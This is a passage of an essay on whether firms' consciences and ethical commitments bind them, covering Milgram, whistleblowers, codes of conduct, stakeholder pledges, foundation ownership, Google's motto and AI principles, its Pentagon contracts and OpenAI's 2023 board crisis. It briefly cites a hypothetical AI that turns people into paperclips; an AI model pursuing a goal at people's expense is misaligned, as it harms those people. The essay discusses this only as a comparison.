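Senior people are also usually further from anyone the firm hurts. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. With the man out of sight in another room, 26 of 40 participants gave the strongest shock. When he sat in the same room, 16 did, and when they had to hold his hand down on a metal plate, 12 did. Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake, but the pattern fits everyday experience. An executive who sees complaints as a line on a chart is in the position of the participants who couldn't see the man.

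Distance isn't always bad, since people who imagined how the sick girl Sheri felt moved her ahead of children who needed help more. But an executive at a distance has to care about people represented by a line on a chart, and the chart doesn't make that easy.

### How conscience gets through

An employee's most direct option is to refuse. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*, and another manager signed it instead. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before the energy company collapsed in 2001, as saying that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused. He added that this was no excuse. Refusal works best when the firm can't easily replace the person, or when its rules don't let anyone else sign in their place.

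Resigning is a stronger protest than objecting from inside the firm, but it often has less influence. The threat to resign may worry a firm that needs the member's skills, but a member who has left can no longer object at meetings. If scrupulous people are the most likely to resign, the remaining members will be less scrupulous on average than the original group.

One conscientious employee may be enough to expose a harm by whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to someone who could stop it. This reverses the mouse experiment, where one selfish person was enough to kill the mice. If a hundred employees know about a fraud and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is 87%. If only ten know, it is 18%. A firm that divides up its work therefore has fewer potential whistleblowers as well as fewer people with a guilty conscience. In practice,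 the chances aren't independent, because each person may wait for another to speak first.

The report also has to reach somebody who will act on it. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the chairman about the company's accounts, and Enron went bankrupt that December. McDonald told the commission investigating the *Challenger* disaster about the engineers' objections. Thiokol demoted him, then reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress and put him in charge of redesigning the seals. His conscience affected what the company did, but only after the astronauts had died and Congress had stepped in.

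Potential recruits have influence too. If talented engineers won't work for a firm they think is harmful, the firm has to change, pay them more or hire people who mind less. This gives the most power to people whose skills are scarce, such as the Google engineers who have protested against some of their employer's projects, and less to warehouse workers with the same objections, who are easier to replace.

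A founder with enough votes can bypass most of these obstacles. Kuipers thinks checks and balances inside a large firm usually prevent even a founder or chief executive from substantially changing its priorities. Those checks stop good intentions as well as bad ones, but they are weak when the founder controls the board. Craig Newmark didn't need to persuade anyone below him that craigslist should leave most advertisements free. But when a founder has this much control, everyone else depends on his conscience, and once he leaves, the firm may drop any value that only he held.

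### Whether human staff set a limit

Some writers think a firm's human staff at least keep it from doing the worst things. Arbital discusses a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, and says that even tobacco companies consist of humans who might balk at being turned into paperclips. It adds that most firms don't act in a unified way against the personal interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders.

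This argument is convincing about harm to the members themselves, but much less so about harm to other people, because employees can refuse to be turned into paperclips out of pure self-interest. Tobacco companies had no trouble finding staff to sell cigarettes long after the evidence that smoking kills was public.

Falk and colleagues cite a far worse example from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with German doctors who had worked at Auschwitz. The doctors selected which prisoners would go straight to the gas chambers and which would live for the time being. One common justification was that the killing would go on whether or not they took part. These doctors saw their victims and knew what would happen to them, so neither distance nor divided knowledge explains what they did.

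The doctors worked for a state, but private firms took part too. J. A. Topf & Sons, a family engineering company in Erfurt, built ovens for the Auschwitz crematoria, and its engineers went to the camp to install them. In 1942, Fritz Sander, an engineer at the firm, designed a furnace that would burn bodies continuously. Wartime Germany was an extreme setting, in which the state wanted the killing and punished its opponents, but the members' conscience is not much protection if it gives way when it is needed most.

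Employees can slow a firm that wants to do something terrible, but they can't always stop it. The firm may have to deceive them, pay them more, replace those who refuse and hope that the rest keep quiet, all of which takes time and sometimes fails. Employees are the greatest obstacle when the plan needs many people who understand it and can't easily be replaced. They are the least obstacle when a few willing people are enough, either because the others don't know what they are working on or because software does the rest of the work.

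## What makes a commitment bind a firm

Since outsiders can't count on a firm's employees to protect them, they need another reason to trust its promises. Suppose Acme, the imaginary chemical maker, promises the towns downstream that it will never put solvent in the river. The promise binds Acme, in the sense used here, if it changes what Acme does when breaking it would be profitable.

### The price of a promise

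Let G be what Acme gains by breaking the promise, before any penalty. Let p be the chance that somebody finds out, L what Acme loses if they do, and H the harm to other people. Let w be the weight that Acme gives this harm in its decisions. If w is 0, Acme ignores the harm, and if w is 1, it counts a pound of other people's losses like a pound of its own. Acme keeps its promise if

G ≤ pL + wH

Suppose dumping the solvent saves £10 million and discovery would cost £40 million. If w is 0, Acme keeps its word only if p is at least 10/40 = 0.25. Now suppose the harm comes to £30 million and w is 0.2. The harm then counts for £6 million in Acme's decision, so the expected penalty has to cover only the remaining £4 million, and a p of 0.1 is enough.

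In this model, a firm will break any promise for enough money. With the last set of figures, Acme would turn down £10 million to pollute the river but accept £11 million. The model is crude, because it puts a money value on illness and dead fish, and few committees add up consequences so precisely. But it shows why w matters most when discovery is unlikely. If p is zero, a firm that fears only penalties will pollute for any profit, whereas a firm with a w of 0.2 will still refuse anything up to £6 million.

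Acme needn't feel anything to have a w above zero. Its finance department could add 20p to the cost of every proposal for each £1 of damage it would do to outsiders, and a spreadsheet could apply the rule. Some companies already add a notional charge for each tonne of carbon emissions before they decide whether to build a plant. A flat ban on dumping solvent works like a very high w. So ethical commitments can bind a firm that lacks empathy, if "bind" means influencing what it does.

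A person's concern for others is harder to switch off, though. Priya, the nurse, can't just decide to stop minding whether a child is in pain, but Acme's board can vote to cut w from 0.2 to 0.1, and it has most reason to do so when there is a lot of money to gain. Acme would then pollute the river, because £4 million plus £3 million is less than £10 million. The manager who proposed the dumping could get the same result without a vote by estimating the harm at £10 million instead of £30 million.

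Even a company that measures harm honestly can miss some of it. Between 2002 and 2005, Yu studied a large Chinese factory that made shoes for Reebok. Reebok's code of conduct had curbed the worst abuses there, but workers now had to work faster for less pay.

It therefore matters who sets w, who measures H, and whether anything stops the firm from changing either when it is tempted. The main commitment devices, which are arrangements that make breaking a promise costly or impossible, differ in these respects:

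| Device | What it changes | Who can enforce it | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and liability | p and L | Regulators, prosecutors and people with a legal claim | Legislatures, and sometimes courts |
| Contract | L | The other party | Both parties together |
| Audit and disclosure | p | Whoever receives the findings and can act on them | The firm, unless a law or contract requires them |
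| Reputation | L | Customers, investors and recruits | Nobody formally, but people forget |
| Purpose in the charter | w | Usually only shareholders | The board and shareholders |
| Foundation ownership | Who sets w | The foundation's board, under light supervision | In Denmark, nobody can take back the founder's gift |
| Code of conduct | Mainly p and L for employees | Managers | The board |

### Penalties and the chance of discovery

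Even a large penalty may not be enough to deter a firm from misconduct. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, study the American company DuPont, which for six decades emitted PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. They used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct how the decision to pollute looked to DuPont. In a 2017 summary, they calculated that even managers who foresaw every later legal bill would have chosen to pollute if they put the chance of discovery below 19%. In terms of the model, with w at zero, this means the penalty was only about five times what DuPont saved.

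Delay was a large part of the problem. According to a later summary of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a long gap between emitting a chemical and paying for it weakens the deterrent. If Acme can earn 8% a year on its money, it needs to set aside only £8.6 million today to pay a £40 million bill in twenty years. If polluting saves it £10 million now, it comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught.

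Shapira and Zingales point out that a company controls most of the information about its own pollution, so DuPont also had some control over p. They thought polluting had been a reasonable bet partly because other users of the chemical, such as 3M, had escaped heavy liability. In 2023, however, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. Even so, the prospect of a bill decades later would hardly have deterred a manager in the 1980s.

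According to Shapira and Zingales, preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage it did to people's health. G was therefore smaller than H, and a company with a w of 1 would have stopped polluting even if it had been sure nobody would find out.

Limited liability also caps L. Suppose Acme runs its plant through a subsidiary with assets of only £15 million. A court may award the towns £40 million, but they can collect at most £15 million unless they can make Acme itself pay. If w is zero, the chance of discovery needed to deter the subsidiary rises from 25% to 67%.

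Acme could deal with both problems by signing a contract with the towns and leaving £40 million with a bank, which would pay them if solvent reached the river. Acme couldn't drop that promise without the towns' consent. The sum would have to bear some relation to the harm, because English and American courts may refuse to enforce a payment that is really a punishment. The promise also has to be specific, such as keeping solvent out of the river, because a judge would struggle to decide whether Acme had kept a promise to be good for the world.

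A contract like this is worth little if nobody tests the water. Audits can raise p, but a firm may be able to deceive the auditors. In 2004, the researcher Niklas Egels-Zandén interviewed 108 workers outside Chinese toy factories without warning their employers. He found that the factories were breaking the code of the multinational firm they supplied and had deceived its inspectors about how they operated. About five years later, he returned to the four factories that were still open and found that workers' rights had improved substantially. He attributed this to closer monitoring and more outside pressure. The factories that had closed may have been the worst ones, so this is weak evidence about the industry. But the first visit shows that interviewing workers away from their managers can reveal violations that factories hide from inspectors.

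A firm caught in misconduct can lose far more from damage to its reputation than from the fine, but the threat of that loss protects some victims much better than others. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied what happened to firms' share prices when British regulators penalised them. British regulators make only one public announcement, with full details of the penalty, which makes it easier to separate the reputational loss from the fine. They found that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it was associated only with misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not third parties.

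On those figures, a £4 million fine for cheating customers would cost a firm almost £40 million in total. The same fine for harming strangers would cost only £4 million, so a firm that stood to gain £10 million would pay it. The difference makes sense, because a bank that has cheated its customers may cheat them again, while a steelworks that buys additives from Acme loses nothing when the fish die. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers recommended much greater penalties for harming third parties. But the study covered only financial regulation, and several Rio Tinto executives lost their jobs after Juukan Gorge, even though the victims weren't customers. Still, a general promise not to harm people is largely a promise to third parties, so there is little reason to expect a firm to keep it for fear of losing customers.

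### Codes of conduct

Most large firms have a code of conduct, and researchers have often tested whether codes work. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008) reviewed 79 studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*. About 35% of them concluded that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study suggested that codes could do harm.

Even this modest record may overstate how well codes work. Most of the studies (61%) asked people for their impressions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Only four studies used more or less objective data. One of the most thorough checked 485 American manufacturers against the civil actions that four federal agencies brought between 1973 and 1980, and found a slight link between codes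 and civil actions that could have been due to chance. That result is also hard to interpret, because a firm that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to write a code. Kaptein and Schwartz were not hostile to codes; Kaptein had helped more than forty companies develop them.

A binding commitment has to hold when the firm would be better off breaking it, and some of the successes don't test that. Kaptein had earlier studied a new code at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, and six months after its introduction, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. If the code caused this, it was useful, but it got employees to do something that was already in the airport's interest.

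In a 1982 experiment, participants imagined that their boss had made a mistake in a report that made a break-even project seem very profitable. The boss wanted them to sign his version and destroy the real figures. One group learned that the company's code didn't cover the situation. The other learned that the code granted amnesty to any employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz object that this shows only that managers have more influence than codes, not that codes have none. That seems right, but if managers have more influence than a code, the code can't do much to bind the firm, because managers make most of the firm's decisions.

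A company's code of conduct usually works by changing employees' incentives. A supervisor who lets solvent into the river may lose her job. But if the board orders her to do it, nobody inside the company can sack the board, and the board can also rewrite the code.

What managers do about a code seems to matter more than whether the firm has one. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that the existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed. This rose to 32% in a fuller model that included the code's content, how often and how well the firm communicates it, and whether senior and local managers make it part of the firm's work. Under some conditions, codes were counterproductive. Most studies from the decade after 2005 report some benefit from codes, but many still rely on questionnaires, and the benefit often depends on managers' commitment.

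### Pledges to stakeholders

A promise by a firm's leaders ought to bind the firm better than a code for its staff, since the leaders can change its goals. In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, committing to deliver value to all their stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

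If this had raised w, we would expect some sign of it in the rules and incentives that guide directors. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) reviewed more than six hundred documents from the 128 publicly traded American companies that had joined the statement. Almost a hundred of these companies updated their governance guidelines in the next two years, but hardly any changed their description of the company's purpose, and most of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders come first. Only one company's bylaws mentioned stakeholders in any relevant way. The companies commonly paid directors partly in shares, but Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that linked directors' pay to other stakeholders' interests.

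Shareholders at 26 of the companies made proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said explicitly that joining the statement didn't require any change in how they treated stakeholders.

The companies may not even have promised anything. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that chief executives who intended to change their companies' purpose would at least have consulted their boards. A chief executive who signs alone may be expressing her own opinion, which the firm has never adopted through its procedures.

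Bebchuk and Tallarita had called the statement a public relations move before they did this research. A firm's documents also aren't the same as its conduct. A company that already treated its workers well could honestly say it had nothing to change, but if it changed none of its rules or incentives, treating them badly became no harder than before. *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* reports very limited evidence that stakeholders were better off in the years after the statement, while executives' pay rose significantly.

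### Purpose in the charter

A firm can go further and put its purpose in its charter, its founding legal document. In Delaware it can become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names some benefit to society. Its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of other people the company's conduct materially affects. Newmark and Buckmaster got into legal trouble at craigslist partly because they openly put something else ahead of shareholders' interests, which directors of a benefit corporation have much more freedom to do.

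The law doesn't set how much weight the other interests should get, however, so a w of 0.01 might count as balancing. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the people whom the company harms, and the shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Since 2020, the board and a simple majority of the voting shares have been able to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation, unless its charter requires more.

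Maryland created the first benefit corporations in 2010 and Delaware followed in 2013, so there is little evidence yet of how they behave when their purpose becomes very expensive. Some American states have long had weaker laws that permit directors of ordinary companies to protect stakeholders. Fortune (2020) reports that Bebchuk and Tallarita also studied how companies behaved under these laws and found no evidence that the companies protected stakeholders more often. Permitting a positive w evidently has little effect by itself.

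The people who do the balancing may also lose their jobs. Danone, a French food company, wrote social and environmental goals into its founding document in 2020, with more than 99% of votes in favor. Less than a year later, after pressure from investors unhappy with its financial results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. The goals remained in the document. Faber may have deserved to go, and Danone may have pursued its goals just as seriously without him, but his successors knew that the board had removed him after investors complained.

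### Giving the firm to a foundation

A founder who doesn't trust future shareholders can leave the company to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit body that controls an ordinary company and won't sell it. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) explains that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's hundred largest companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882. A founder who gives shares to a Danish foundation can't take them back. The foundation's board usually appoints its own new members, who receive a fixed fee that doesn't depend on profits. Nobody can therefore buy the company to abandon its values, and the people in control don't get richer by abandoning them.

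Hardly anyone can make the foundation's directors keep those values, either. A Danish regulator checks that the foundation obeys the law and its charter, but it can't interfere in business decisions, and it can replace board members only for gross violations. Private parties generally have no right to sue over mismanagement. Standard economic theory predicts that directors with so little to gain or fear will run a company badly.

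Yet Hansmann and Thomsen report that these companies have been about as profitable as others in Denmark, with steadier earnings. The comparison may favour them slightly, because foreign firms often buy highly profitable Danish companies that foundations don't own, which then drop out of the figures. Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their competitors, while larger ones do better. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) find that listed foundation-owned companies around the world do at least as well as similar companies. Schröder and Thomsen received funding from several such foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's. Even if foundation-owned companies actually perform a little worse than these studies find, they can clearly survive for a long time without owners who push for profit.

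Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social performance, which is some evidence that they treat outsiders better. According to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, their overall scores were about eight percentage points higher. They also kept up their environmental and social activities during the financial crisis, which is better evidence of commitment than their conduct in good years.

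An earlier version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, found a smaller advantage. Foundation-owned companies did better than family-owned ones but were merely no worse than companies with ordinary investors. These ratings also depend partly on what companies say about themselves. Founders who give their companies to foundations are unusual, and they may have built unusually considerate companies beforehand. Companies rarely move into or out of foundation ownership, so researchers can't easily compare the same company before and after.

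A foundation also protects only what its charter requires it to. The Hempel Foundation's charter makes continuing and developing the paint company it owns the first priority, and giving the remaining profits to good causes the second. A board could follow that charter faithfully and give no weight to people living near a paint factory. In 2022, by contrast, the family of Patagonia's founder put the clothing company's voting shares in a trust meant to protect the company's environmental values, and gave the other shares to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on the environment.

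### How hard repeal should be

Making every promise permanent would be a mistake. A founder in 1930 who worried about fires might have committed his company to always insulating its buildings with asbestos. His successors would then have had to choose between breaking the promise and endangering people's health.

Making repeal slow may be enough. If Acme had to announce any change to its solvent rule two years in advance, its board could still correct a mistake, but it couldn't drop the rule to collect £10 million this month. Someone other than Acme has to be able to enforce the delay, because if it were just another company policy, the board could repeal the delay and the rule on the same afternoon.

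The obvious people to decide whether a firm may change a promise are those the promise is meant to protect. If Acme's contract let it change its rule against dumping solvent only with the towns' consent, the towns would have good reason to agree when a new filter made the rule pointless, but not just because dumping had become more profitable.

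## Corporate promises under pressure: Google's motto and the AI developers' pledges

Paul Buchheit, Google's 23rd employee and later the creator of Gmail, proposed the motto "Don't be evil" at a meeting about company values in 2000, according to Jessica Livingston's book *Founders at Work*. (Another account says his colleague Amit Patel suggested it a year earlier.) Buchheit said he wanted something that "would be hard to take out" once it was in. He also meant it as a jab at competitors who, in his view, were exploiting their users. No law or contract has ever stopped Google from removing the motto. The only difficulty is that removing it would make the company look as if it planned to do something wrong.

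### The motto inside Google

In 2013, Eric Schmidt said on an American radio quiz show that he had thought "Don't be evil" was "the stupidest rule ever" when Google's founders recommended it to him. He changed his mind after a meeting where an engineer cited the motto against a planned advertising product, which Google eventually cancelled. If Schmidt remembered this correctly, the motto was then one of Google's own commitments and not just a slogan. But the story is weaker evidence because Schmidt was Google's chairman when he told it, and because we don't know how much money the product would have made.

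The motto had a fairly specific meaning in 2004. Page followed it in Google's letter to prospective shareholders by explaining that Google didn't take payment for search results and clearly labelled its advertisements, much as a good newspaper keeps advertisers out of its articles. Users could check at least the labels. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, pointed out in 2009 that the law required this separation anyway. The rest of the promise was vaguer. Page was willing to forgo "some short term gains", but he also expected Google's shares to become more valuable if it met its responsibility to the world. He didn't say what Google would do if being good turned out to be unprofitable in the long run too.

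Brin was more definite when *Playboy* interviewed the founders that year. According to Lowe's *Google Speaks* (2009), he said the motto was real and was a written code. Google's early code of conduct did open with the motto, and described the code's most important audience as "within our own walls".

People outside Google also found its motto useful. In *Why Googlers should read Anil Dash's post*, Matt Cutts, then an engineer at Google, describes outsiders who wrote to ask the company to encrypt more of its services. Gmail already let users choose to encrypt everything, which was more than other large email providers offered, but people expected more of Google. Cutts found such complaints frustrating but thought they helped keep the company on track. A motto can restrain a firm even if its managers don't believe in it, because people are angrier with a hypocrite than with a company that never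 promised anything. That anger also gives the firm a reason to mention its motto less often.

### China

The motto was less helpful when both choices looked bad. In January 2006, Google opened a Chinese search site that left out results the government had banned. Schmidt said the company had used an "evil scale" and decided that not serving Chinese users would be worse. There was some reason to think so, since Google told users when it had removed something, which gave them a hint of what the government was hiding. In Kuria's *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups* (2017), Buchheit brought up China when an interviewer asked him about Google's mistakes. He called it a difficult trade-off and thought Google had stayed about as true to the motto as an organisation of its size could.

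In January 2010, Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring its search results in China, and in March it redirected its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. As a result, Google lost most of its search business in China, which had more internet users than any other country. According to press reports at the time, Brin, who had spent his early childhood in the Soviet Union, pushed for the decision despite Schmidt's doubts.

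Google's departure from China is the best evidence that the founders' votes could protect the company's values. Few chief executives could have left China without worrying about their shareholders. The evidence is imperfect because Google was well behind its Chinese competitor Baidu and had just found out that operating in China was dangerous, but it could have improved its security and stayed.

The two founders still had more than half the votes in 2018, when the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building a censored search app for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and politicians and human rights groups objected. A Google executive told a Senate committee in 2019 that the company had ended the project. This time employees, journalists and politicians, rather than the founders' votes, seem to have restrained Google.

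### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Employees had won a bigger victory earlier in 2018. Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition that cited the motto and asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work. Some then resigned. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) puts the number at dozens, but Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l'usage militaire de son IA* (2026) puts it at twelve. Google decided not to renew the contract.

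Palantir, a data company more willing to do military work, took over the project. The employees got Google out of drone work, but the Pentagon still got its software, so anyone who cared mainly about the people under the drones had achieved very little.

Days after confirming that it would leave Maven, Google published principles for its work on AI. Google's *AI Principles* excluded four kinds of application:

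- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

These promises are much easier to check than "Don't be evil", but they left Google a lot of discretion. A program that picks out lorries in drone footage may help someone bomb a lorry, but Google could say the program's main purpose is to recognise lorries. Google also allowed itself to pursue a harmful technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It ended the list by warning that it "may evolve". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

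In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The principles may have cost Google revenue, but if it couldn't have won the contract without those certifications, it gave up nothing by withdrawing. By late 2021, Google was pursuing the Pentagon's cloud business again.

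### How the motto moved to the last line

Google rewrote its code of conduct while the Maven petition was circulating. It had become a subsidiary of a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015. Roberts (2015) noticed that Alphabet left the motto out of its code and told employees to "do the right thing" instead. Google kept the motto in the preface to its code until some time between 21 April and 4 May 2018.

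Many headlines then announced that Google had removed "Don't be evil". Search Engine Journal called those reports inaccurate, because the code of conduct still used the word "evil" once, in its closing line, down from four times. A version updated in January 2024 also ends with an instruction to employees not to be evil and to speak up if they see something that isn't right, though Fortune (2025) described the motto as "dead and buried".

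The edit did change the motto's role. The old preface presented the code as a way to put "Don't be evil" into practice, while the newer one presents it as a way to put "Google's values" into practice. Quartz found that much of the language was the same but that the result felt quite different, and described what remained as corporate jargon. There is no public evidence that Google made the change because of Maven. It would have been a poor way to calm the protesters, since the motto was still in the code's last line for them to quote.

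### The employees who sued

Three former employees quoted Google's motto in a lawsuit against the company. In 2019, they had circulated a petition asking Google to promise not to work with US Customs and Border Protection. Google fired them that November, alleging "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, which they denied. In May 2021, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing them. They sued six months later.

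The three argued that "don't be evil" must mean something, because it is part of Google's code and employees may lose their jobs if they don't follow the code. They said that they were following this instruction when Google fired them. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms and could interpret this one. Google settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so no jury ruled on what the phrase means.

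A victory would have protected employees who objected to a contract, but not the people whom the contract might harm. Migrants at the border have no employment contract with Google and couldn't have sued under its code. The code also gives employees little power over Google. An employee who thinks the company is breaking the code can tell her manager, the legal department or the ethics office. If her complaint is about the chief executive, she can also write to a committee of Alphabet's board. Google prohibits retaliation against her, but all these people can decline to act on her complaint.

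### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the four exclusions from its AI Principles. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google replaced them with a promise to use "appropriate human oversight", due diligence, and feedback mechanisms to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Fortune (2025) notes that the post did not mention the old promises, and that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter to the company criticising its new commitments, such as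 one to "pursue AI responsibly", as vague. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

Google's argument deserves some weight. Someone will build AI for democratic armies, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, many people who had disliked defence work came to think it was necessary. That would be a good reason to relax the exclusion on weapons, but not to drop the one on surveillance. The surveillance exclusion covered only surveillance that broke international norms, which a democracy shouldn't need in order to lead in AI.

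Google didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the change, because it had written the principles alone and had said from the start that they might evolve. Even a promise to someone else may not have been much stronger. *Time* reported in 2024 that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders, including Hassabis, obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. In 2025, Hassabis helped explain why Google had dropped its public version of that promise.

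### The classified contract

Google's military business grew quickly after that. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched a platform that gave all its staff access to Gemini, Google's AI model, for unclassified work. The Pentagon then asked to use Gemini for classified work, under a contract that would allow any lawful use.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse. Their main argument was that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google can't see what anyone asks Gemini there or what they do with the answers. Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026) quotes their warning that harmful uses might happen "without our knowledge", and their appeal to him to act on the values on which the company was built.

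Google signed the same day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the terms, first reported by The Information. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the phrase "is not intended for" has no legal force. On his reading, the Pentagon could use Gemini for mass surveillance without breaching the contract, though it would know that Google disapproved.

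Google's spokesperson called the deal an extension of an existing agreement and said that the company still opposed those uses. This opposition may be sincere, but it can have very little effect, because Google would probably not find out about such a use and has no right to stop one if it does. The only firm limit left is the law, and a company can promise that its customer will obey the law without having values of its own.

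The contract's value probably doesn't explain the decision. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026) cites a Reuters report that such deals are worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Google probably had more to fear from refusing. Two months earlier, the AI developer Anthropic had turned down similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already made classified deals.

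Employees also had less power than in 2018. About one employee in twenty signed the Maven petition, but only roughly one in three hundred signed the 2026 letter, because far fewer people signed and the company had more than doubled in size. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Maven petition had weeks to collect names. Fear may also explain part of the difference. Clubic reports that a third of those who signed in 2026 asked to remain anonymous in case of retaliation, and Google had dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. More than twenty directors and vice-presidents signed under their own names, though.

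Collins (2026) reports in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". In July, Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which describes senior managers insisting that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the limits he had written for government contracts, but he says nobody at Google evaluated them. He also appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. If Turner's account is right, conscientious objections reached people very near the top of the company and made no difference.

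Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that in October the BBC spoke to several more people who had left DeepMind or were about to. There is no sign that any of these departures has changed the contract. Google is also not the only company with such an agreement. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with classified-network agreements.

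Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but kept just over half the shareholder votes. In 2004, Page had told new investors that the founders' voting control would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. That control protects the company from investors who might force it to abandon its values for money, but no investor forced Google to sign the Pentagon contract. The founders can use their votes to keep a promise, but other shareholders cannot outvote them if they decide to break it.

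The motto did not prevent the deal, but employees can still use it to say what is wrong, and Google cannot deny having said it. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind scientist, wrote that the deal quite clearly violated "don't be evil" on many levels.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid the problem of shareholders by setting it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has none. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises that if another careful project whose values it shares comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. But OpenAI decides whether the other project is careful enough and close enough, so it can always find that the conditions aren't met.

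Computing power is expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company to attract investors. The nonprofit's board controlled this company, and the earliest investors could make at most a hundred times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The board used its control in November 2023, when four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats. Although the directors formally answered only to humanity, they couldn't run an AI company without employees or computers.

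Google's employees had mostly tried to hold the company to its promises, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated the directors whose job was to do that. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which gave them a reason to want stability. But they may also have thought the directors had made a mistake, and the directors explained themselves very badly. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI's staff would choose money over safety, but better evidence that a board with legal control can have little real power.

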